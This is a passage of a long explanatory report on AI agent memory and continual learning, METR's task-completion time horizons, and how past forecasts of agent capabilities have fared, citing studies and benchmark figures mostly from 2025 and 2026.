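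In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with a different part of the argument. Greenblatt suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably have handled Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody had made it easy to use.

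Greenblatt also thought that most agents in 2025 failed for reasons other than a lack of learning, and that better learning might well come from improving how models use their context.

In December 2025, AI companies were spending heavily on training particular skills into models before release. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, took this as a sign that human-like learning wasn't close, because a model that could learn on the job wouldn't need this training. His argument seems too strong, since a company might still prefer to teach a common skill once rather than have millions of copies of the model learn it separately.

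### Why new training erases old knowledge

The simplest way to put experience into a model's weights is to fine-tune it on one lesson after another:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \Delta_i$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is all the weights before lesson $i$, and $\Delta_i is the change that training on the lesson makes. Each weight contributes to many abilities. Training on lesson 20 changes the weights in whatever direction helps with lesson 20, and nothing in the calculation preserves what the model learned from the first 19. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

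In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small open model 20 invented facts one after another, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when the training used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

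Putting the plain fact in the prompt as one line of notes worked far better than training on 24 examples. With the note, the original model answered 91% correctly, although this figure comes from more lenient marking.

How well the model kept a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. In a separate test, they taught it one fact and then ten more. When the later training used repeated statements, the model correctly answered only 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact, however it had learned that fact. When the later training used varied examples, it correctly answered 44 to 48%. An agent could therefore learn a fact well and still lose it if later training relies on repeated statements.

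O'Neill and colleagues also tried to keep successive updates from interfering with each other by pushing them in different mathematical directions. The score on harder questions rose from 44.4% to 46.7%, which is too small a gain to establish a benefit.

A common remedy is to mix old examples into each new round of training. This requires keeping a record of them, which supports Herd's view that learning in the weights needs a separate memory of events.

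### Smaller and faster updates

Developers often train a small adapter and leave the original weights alone. In the most common type, LoRA, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is a table of original weights and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ have 16 columns and 16 rows respectively, the adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. The original table has 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but a small adapter doesn't prevent forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues' 1% and 46% both come from LoRA training.

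Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. Early versions adapted a model to one puzzle and then discarded the change. The system in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) keeps the change for the rest of a task. When the context window fills up, the agent turns the contents into questions and answers, trains a set of quickly changing weights on them, and continues without a written summary. The agent planning the Lisbon trip might write "What is the earliest she will fly? Nine o'clock." Anything the questions and answers leave out could be lost, as could anything left out of a summary.

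*Cortex* (2026) generates questions about future situations in which a particular experience would be useful, and has the model answer them with that experience in its prompt. It then trains the model on those answers, so that the experience can have the same effect without being in the prompt. The training data resembles the varied examples that worked best for O'Neill and colleagues.

Google's Titans, which its researchers introduced at the end of 2024, comes closer to Newman's proposal because the memory is part of the network. It is a small network $M$ whose weights change as the model reads. For each token, the model produces a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the memory learns to return the value when it receives the key. Its error is $\ell = \|M(k) - v\|^2$, and the update is:

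$$S_t = \eta S_{t-1} - \lambda \nabla \ell$$
$$M_t = (1-\alpha)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The step size $\lambda$ sets how much the memory changes, $\eta$ carries over part of the previous change, and $\alpha$ makes old contents fade.

Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, and the key and value are both 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = \alpha = 0$, the first reading moves the memory to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.36. The second change is smaller because the text is less surprising the second time. During ordinary training before release, the model learns how to set $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ for each token and which keys and values to produce.

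Google's researchers reported that Titans could find a planted fact in texts of more than two million tokens, more accurately than the models they compared it with. The test measured recall within one long text, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent could learn a job over several months.

Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends the idea to the whole model. It treats a model as learning processes nested inside one another, some changing quickly and others slowly. Google's trial model, Hope, builds on Titans and predicted text and handled long passages better than standard designs. The fast and slow parts roughly match Herd's division between memory for events and gradual learning, except that both are inside the network.

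### Notes and weights on the same tasks

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can learn something by updating its weights that it doesn't learn by keeping notes. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, a series of puzzles that involved working out a rule for changing one coloured grid into another. Each of the 25 rules came up eight times, with a different grid each time. The researchers then stopped all learning and tested the model on new grids for the same rules and on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules.

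They trained an adapter for the model with a method known as DAgger:

1. The model plays a puzzle through an agent scaffold, prime-agent.
2. At each point the model reached, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, writes the reply it would have given. It has expert advice that the smaller model can't see.
3. Training makes the smaller model's replies more like the stronger model's, using all the games so far.
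4. The smaller model continues with its updated adapter.

The teacher therefore corrects situations that the student actually gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.

The table compares this with three kinds of external memory. The agent uses feedback each time it gives a wrong answer or requests an example. The second column shows how much less feedback it used than the same agent with its memory wiped. The last column shows the share of unfamiliar puzzles solved, first by the wiped agent and then by the one that kept what it had learned.

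| What the agent kept | Feedback saved on familiar rules | Unfamiliar puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | 16.5% → 15.5% |
| The teacher's notes, with expert advice for both models | 34% | 24.8% → 20.5% |
| A tested program for each rule, without prime-agent | 65% | 28.5% → 32.6% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 19.2% → 49.0% |

Saved programs did about as well as training on familiar rules, but only training clearly helped with unfamiliar ones. According to Lorica, the success rate on unfamiliar puzzles rose from about 18% to 62% when two users with different puzzles shared one learner.

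Part of the improvement came from learning to use the scaffold. Untrained, the model solved about 31% of the unfamiliar puzzles in a plain loop but only 19% in the prime-agent scaffold, which often stopped early because it couldn't parse an action from the model's replies. So around 12 of the 30 points gained in the one-user experiment only made up for that drop, and the other 18 were an improvement on the untrained model's score in the plain loop.

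Seeing the teacher's playing rules doesn't alone explain those 18 points. When shown the rules, the untrained model solved 22 to 33 of the 100 puzzles in each run, compared with 47 to 52 after training.

Lenton and colleagues tested whether notes could also help with unfamiliar puzzles, whose rules share many basic operations, such as moving a shape or filling an area. They asked GLM-5.3 Flash to save reusable functions for these operations. It saved 75, but 21 of its 25 programs simply called one function containing the whole solution to a single puzzle. They then gave it a library of 131 ready-made functions, but it used them in fewer than a tenth of its attempts and did no better. The problem may therefore be how these models use notes, and a model that broke its solutions into smaller parts might do better.

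The comparison also favours weights in one respect, because the adapter learned from more text than any set of notes could have passed on directly. It trained on 21,047 of the teacher's replies, which came to 21.3 million tokens, or 162 times what the model's context window could hold in the experiment.

More importantly, the model needed a stronger one to learn from. When Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the outcomes of the model's own games, progress stalled after a few early wins. Another method, in which the model learned to imitate itself after seeing the teacher's move, often made it worse. Their main result shows that a small model can learn a skill from a better one, but an agent running on the best available model would have no such teacher.

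A November study from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), tested the same 9-billion-parameter model without a teacher. The model worked through 109 tasks across a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored the agent's work on each task before it could learn from that task.

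The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning and 49.4% of the time with its past attempts in the context window. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised this to 51.6%. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from text, though that text was a record of whole attempts rather than notes.

With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking things up, but it often failed to inspect the current task or check its work. Training its weights partly restored those habits while keeping lookups low. This gives Patel's view some support, since the agent learned facts about the setting well from text, and training helped it work carefully.

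Results from other comparisons conflict on which method is better. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a study of instruction-following in which weight updates beat learning in context. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning adapted best when knowledge changed, but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. Compressing the context reduced computation but did little to help the model learn new tasks. The paper concludes that the best method depends on what has changed, which fits the other results.

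### What makes weight learning hard to deploy

A company that serves everyone with the same weights can send a request to any idle machine. If each user has personal weights, the machine has to load them first. Adapters make this manageable on a small scale, and the server in the *Continual-ARC* experiment held the base model and selected adapters by name. But if each adapter takes 100 megabytes, adapters for a billion users would take 100 petabytes. Ten kilobytes of notes per user would take 10 terabytes, a ten-thousandth as much.

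Training also costs money. The 200 puzzles in the one-user experiment took 263 hours of computing on graphics processors, which cost $1,182. The teacher's replies cost another $71, bringing the total to about $6 a puzzle. In 152 of the 177 rounds of training, the new adapter did no better on the researchers' check, so they kept the old one.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) says that testing is a bigger obstacle to updating an agent's weights than computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and checks that a model works with other software apply only to the exact set of weights tested. If the weights change every week, or differ for each user, the old results no longer describe the model in use. Notes can also change an agent's behaviour without new tests, but a reviewer can read them.

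Correcting a bad lesson is also harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody can delete a fact from weights the way they can delete a row from a database. The weights also don't record which experience changed them, so a developer may be unable to find a false lesson that someone planted. Lenton and colleagues saved every adapter and could restore any earlier one. In a working product, though, restoring Tuesday's adapter would also erase what the agent had learned correctly on Wednesday.

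Privacy makes this more serious, because people may ask a company to delete their data. In 54 cases in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, yet typically 69% of the increase in the fact's probability remained. A model's failure to answer questions about a customer therefore wouldn't prove that the customer's data had gone from its weights.

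Sharing one learner among several users also risks revealing one user's information to another, which Lenton and colleagues acknowledge their benchmark doesn't measure. Giving each user a separate adapter would avoid this problem, but each adapter would learn from only one user's experience, and pooling experience improved the results on unfamiliar puzzles.

These obstacles favour using both methods for different purposes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests storing stable, well-tested knowledge that an agent uses often in its weights, and information that people need to inspect in external stores. A travel-booking agent could keep each customer's dates in a file and learn in its weights, from thousands of bookings, how to spot a hotel website that hides its fees. Developers would still have to decide when a lesson is reliable enough to train on, and whether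 the agent should trust its weights or its files when they conflict. Lenton and colleagues expect the scaffold to become mainly a means of training the model, with fewer and fewer files. In its November experiments on agent memory, by contrast, Anthropic tried to get Claude to write better files.

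## How long a task can agents now complete?

The best agents can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, up from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. Agents succeed at tasks of these lengths only half the time, and they are reliable only on much shorter ones. Both figures come from METR, which has the best available record of progress on long tasks. However, METR's tasks are mostly in programming, and agents start each one with no history.

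### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR measured task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

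1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

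The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as answering a question about a programming language. In the version of the task set that METR used until late 2026, the longest took about 30 hours. One of those was to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

The curve gives the probability $p$ that the agent completes a task of length $t$:

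$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since setting $t = h$ gives $p = 1/2$. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task, because its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first tested it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

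### Horizons at higher success rates

Few people would hand over a job to an agent that fails half the time. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. So $0.25^{1/\beta} = 25/137 = 0.182$, which makes $\beta$ about 0.815. The same curve then gives the horizons at other rates:

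| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

The last row is only a calculation, because METR's data can't support a measurement. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. So the best measure of how long a task agents can complete can't show when they become reliable enough to work unsupervised.

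GPT-5's 80% horizon is also shorter than compounding errors alone would make it. If an agent made mistakes that ruin the task at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. Errors in METR's task lengths probably lower the 80% figures, but METR's rough correction of 20% would only raise GPT-5's to 30 minutes. The rest of the gap is probably there because the model finds some short tasks hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

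### From four minutes to 16 hours

The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a larger set of tasks released in January 2026, with METR's later results.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
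| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than in its first test because METR had changed the tasks. The first four rows predate a March 2026 correction, in which METR removed a statistical penalty that had made its curves too shallow. This lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

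METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March, before its release. An increase in task length from four minutes to 16 hours in three years is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

The exact figure for Mythos Preview means little. When METR added the model in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR was running out of tasks that the agent fails, and it needs plenty of them to find the point where an agent fails half the time.

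By the time of Opus 4.6, these estimates had become sensitive to which tasks were included. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the model's time horizon, then estimated at 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. METR later found that the corrected estimate of 12 hours fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the model did well on them because it was good at the few optimisation problems among them.

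Opus 4.6's failures on very easy tasks even raised its score. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on short tasks flatten it, and a flatter curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates, because METR had no usable measurements for those tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs.

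These uncertainties could bias the estimates in either direction. METR thinks that most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed times, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. That would make the best models' horizons too high. But METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and a task that many people fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that counting those failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

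### How fast the horizon doubles

The rate of growth depends on the period and on the tasks. These are METR's doubling times from January 2026:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks | Growth in a year on the expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

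METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so the second figure in the top row reuses their old estimates.

Adding tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, because estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 went up. The human times affect this growth rate less. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. So the evidence for rapid exponential growth is good, but small differences between two models' horizons are not worth much attention.

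Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily for longer ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models was in the range where difficulty barely rose, so METR's chart probably exaggerates the progress made in 2023 and 2024. Later growth is more impressive by the same analysis.

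METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks than the old ones, which should ease the shortage of long tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

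This fits the earlier results. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 is doubled every 3.6 months, it reaches 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was available. The agreement is only rough because the 12-hour figure was so uncertain, but it is some evidence that the jump to Opus 4.6 was not only noise. That jump had also made forecasts look too low. Cotra (2026) revisited one of her own in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, seven weeks after making it.

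### Tasks that need little memory

Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) suggested that METR's tasks might need little long-term memory, and so might favour agents that have none.

METR's description of its tasks suggests that an agent with an excellent memory for past jobs could get the same score as one that forgets everything between them. METR designs the tasks so that someone with no background knowledge, such as a freelancer or a new employee, can do them, and the agent makes each attempt independently. An agent therefore gains nothing from having done similar work before or from knowing what a particular client wants.

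METR's tasks need memory within a single job. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could solve them at the same time.

The horizon tests whether an agent can keep track of one long job and change its approach when something fails. Herd also worried that agents might stall on long tasks because they forgot which parts they had finished. The horizon's growth since then suggests that forgetting has not been a serious obstacle in programming, where the code serves as a record.

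The Lisbon trip is a different kind of work because the traveller changes her mind, the agent has to ask her questions, and what it learned on Monday matters on Thursday. In late 2025, none of METR's tasks involved going back and forth with a person.

### Other kinds of work

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for tasks like navigating an airline's website. The ratio dates from 2025 and may have shrunk since.

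Length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no clear relation to the chance of success, though better-paid jobs presumably take longer. The author discussing this result for METR did not know why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method more successfully to mathematical programming problems. It treats the resulting time horizons as a summary of one benchmark, because they would change with different problems or people.

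The most important limitation of METR's original tasks may be that a program can score them. Companies can use tasks like these for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found progress speeding up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

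METR's November update tested this by adding tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Many skilled programmers would fail these tasks too, but the results show that a week-long horizon in software doesn't carry over to them.

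Data from inside AI companies suggests a similar gap. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that extrapolations of METR's chart at an 80% success rate are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. These ratios overstate the case against METR, because Naam uses horizons inferred from models' scores on another index instead of horizons METR measured. But the conversion from that index is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

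### Long projects outside METR's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher's direction, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The agents translated an existing human proof into a form that a computer could check at every step.

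This is far more work than any task in METR's old set, but it suits agents unusually well. A proof divides into many smaller results that different agents can work on at the same time. The proof checker also rejects any invalid step immediately, so mistakes don't build up as they would in a long unchecked job. The project shows that agents can sustain a very large piece of work when they have a person to direct them and a reliable checker, which work such as a company's marketing plan lacks.

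In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run could take more than 20 million tokens. The best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered.

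Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment the context window filled up, which suggests that running out of memory wasn't the main cause. They tested models from early 2025, when time horizons on software tasks were around an hour, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, set models a more demanding test: its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the models failed every task. By October, the group had a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and use tools, and people marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

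A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A report with the average score of 82% may still need a colleague to find and fix the remaining problems. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

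## How long were these functions expected to take, and how have the forecasts fared?

In 2023, people writing about AutoGPT mostly expected useful memory and planning too soon, though few named a year. Since 2025, forecasters have given dates from 2026 to about 2035 for when an agent will learn a job the way an employee does. The 2026 forecast has until the end of December to come true, and it probably won't.

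Many forecasters discuss these functions together with AGI, but the two could arrive at different times. An agent could remember a client's wishes perfectly and still be a poor scientist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that AGI requires learning on the job.

### 2023: forecasts without dates

In April 2023, Mowshowitz predicted that programs like AutoGPT would stay severely limited in the short term. Mowshowitz expected the successful agents to do bounded tasks with clear subtasks, rely on a known pool of tricks and sometimes stop to ask a person for help. Important economic effects were expected to begin with a model about as capable as GPT-4.5 or, if that took a long time, in "something like a year". Mowshowitz, who was forecasting agents rather than AGI, called this a guess and found it hard to tell whether to think in weeks, months or years.

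Most of the forecast held up. The agents that sold well in 2024 were narrow, as predicted. The predicted timeline of a year was too short, but the guess about the model was roughly right. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and evidence from programming suggests the change came around then or a little later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes trials in which AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers, while more recent models sped developers up. The true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest, because some developers declined to take part or left out work they expected AI to accelerate.

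Mowshowitz did worse on a smaller point. Users had to watch AutoGPT in case it got caught in a loop, and he thought the looping was easy enough to fix. METR's agents still got caught in loops later that year, as did the coding agent OpenCode in a much more recent test.

Herd wrote that same month that "we should not expect long delays" in giving language models memory and executive function, though highly functional versions would take more than a few weeks. Early versions of each part already existed and looked easy to extend. The work was also cheap enough for individuals and small companies to contribute, unlike training large models. Herd distinguished this from achieving AGI, and thought the additions alone probably wouldn't make 2023 models dangerous.

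In 2025, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory and conceded that developers were facing more challenges than expected. Anthropic launched its memory tool later that year. A delay of more than two years is long in this field, so the forecast looks wrong for memory. But Herd had also warned in 2023 that larger models might overtake the approach, which is close to what happened with planning.

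The writer Sarah Constantin expected no dangerous, goal-driven artificial general intelligence in the 2020s and probably none in the 2030s. A short forum summary, *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, gives her expected wait as more than ten years. She thought such a system would need a causal model of the world, and goals that stay the same when its understanding of the world changes. She believed language models were far from having either, and that the financial incentives to solve these problems weren't very strong.

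Mowshowitz disagreed. He expected that years of tinkering with scaffolds could give agents goals about as steady as a person's, and that real agents would be too valuable for companies to ignore. He was right about the second point, since OpenAI and Meta now compete to sell general agents. Constantin's date can be proved wrong only if someone builds such an AGI in the three years left of the 2020s. Some agents keep working towards a goal through a week-long software task, which is some evidence against her reasons, but the meaning of the goal rarely changes in such tasks.

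Steve Newman also gave no date in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, which puts the long-term memory needed for complex work "one or more breakthroughs away". Agents can now edit their notes and use several kinds of memory together, two of the abilities Newman thought were missing. They still largely lack search as selective as he called for, and training for choices whose benefits might take two years to appear, such as what to remember while writing a novel.

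Newman may have been right that a breakthrough had to come first. Newman wrote that a model would have to learn to take a long series of useful steps before it could manage a database well, and reasoning models learned something like that through reinforcement learning.

### 2024: removing the models' handicaps

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. The abstract of a later talk, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two of the three trends it cites are growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency, each by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. Together they give a tenfold gain a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner expected this to produce another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

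The third trend was "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. The essay predicted context windows long enough to introduce a model to a whole job, more computation for thinking before answering, and full use of a computer. Part of the argument for its headline AGI forecast is therefore about memory and planning.

OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that did the extra thinking, within months of the forecast. Context windows have grown as expected, but filling one with company documents hasn't made a model perform like an experienced employee. Agents can use computers, though in 2025 they were far worse at tasks on a screen than at programming. The forecast date for AGI is still a year away.

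### 2025: from a year of agents to a decade

Herd argued in a 2025 essay that agents' memory needed no breakthrough. Developers could manage the context window, search a store of past events or train the model further, and Herd saw no obvious roadblock to any of the three. Herd thought memory might be pretty good by the time agents were competent enough to use it. This forecast has held up well for memory stored as notes, and less well for memory trained into the model's weights. Herd wrote that a newer technique had all but eliminated catastrophic forgetting, but forgetting was still severe in O'Neill and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

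*AI 2027*, a scenario that several forecasters published in April 2025, describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research. It is mainly about general AI, but it also includes a path to continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience gained in use. One of the forecasters described that path in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. In the scenario, companies first train their models further every week, then every day, partly on data from real work. This clumsy method exists by early 2027, and a better one replaces it around the middle of the year.

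By August 2025, progress was behind the scenario, which had models solving 85% of SWE-bench problems by then. The best score was about 75%. A graph published with the scenario projected that agents would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, but GPT-5 had reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks. A co-author agreed that progress was slower than forecast, but said that the graph simplified the underlying model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version.

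Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gave the clearest dates. Patel would take an even bet on each of these:

- By 2028, an AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. It has to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and send the form to the tax authority.
- By 2032, an AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

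The tax forecast was a reply to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic who expected an agent to do this reliably by the end of 2026. Patel thought that was too soon, for three reasons. Training would be slow because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. There was no huge collection of recorded computer use to learn from, as there was of text. Even simple ideas take a long time to get working, as the two years between GPT-4 and o1 showed.

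Patel's 2032 date is for a memory function, but he expected that function to have general consequences because copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs. The *AI 2027* author gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028. The two otherwise agreed fairly closely about 2028. Their dates differed because the *AI 2027* author expected AI to be better than people at programming early that year and to speed up research on everything else, including learning. If Patel's date implies four more years of research from early 2028, that research would have to go about five times as fast to finish by December 2028.

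Greenblatt gave some support to this order of events in a reply to Patel, expecting AI to automate AI research before it could learn from as few examples as the best human learners need. Another reader objected that a problem that required a breakthrough could take decades, however many people worked on it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that AI systems would learn continually, but not in the way people do, just as engineers built airliners without copying birds. Lambert saw the problem as getting the right information to the model, and cited GPT-5 Pro's estimate that everything published in the newsletter would come to only 500,000 tokens. Lambert expected AI systems to handle such context better in 2026 and to adapt in a way that felt rapid in 2027.

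The 2026 part of this has largely come true, with products such as Anthropic's memory files and OpenAI's Dots. The 2027 part is more doubtful, because agents still improve only modestly with experience.

Karpathy gave the longest forecast for agents. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that it would take about ten years to make agents work as well as an employee or intern whom someone would choose to hire. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well enough and didn't remember what people told them. The interview's title mentions only AGI, but his forecast covers both agents and AGI, and the reasons he gave were about agents.

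Karpathy was reacting to claims that 2025 was the "year of agents", which Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, attributes to OpenAI's Greg Brockman among others. The two slogans conflict less than they seem to because, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in a blog post about the interview, Karpathy was using a different definition of an agent. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. Models that choose actions in a loop were already useful for programming that year, but in Epoch AI's tests in November 2026, still none met its standard for an employee on any task.

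### 2026: is continual learning nearly solved?

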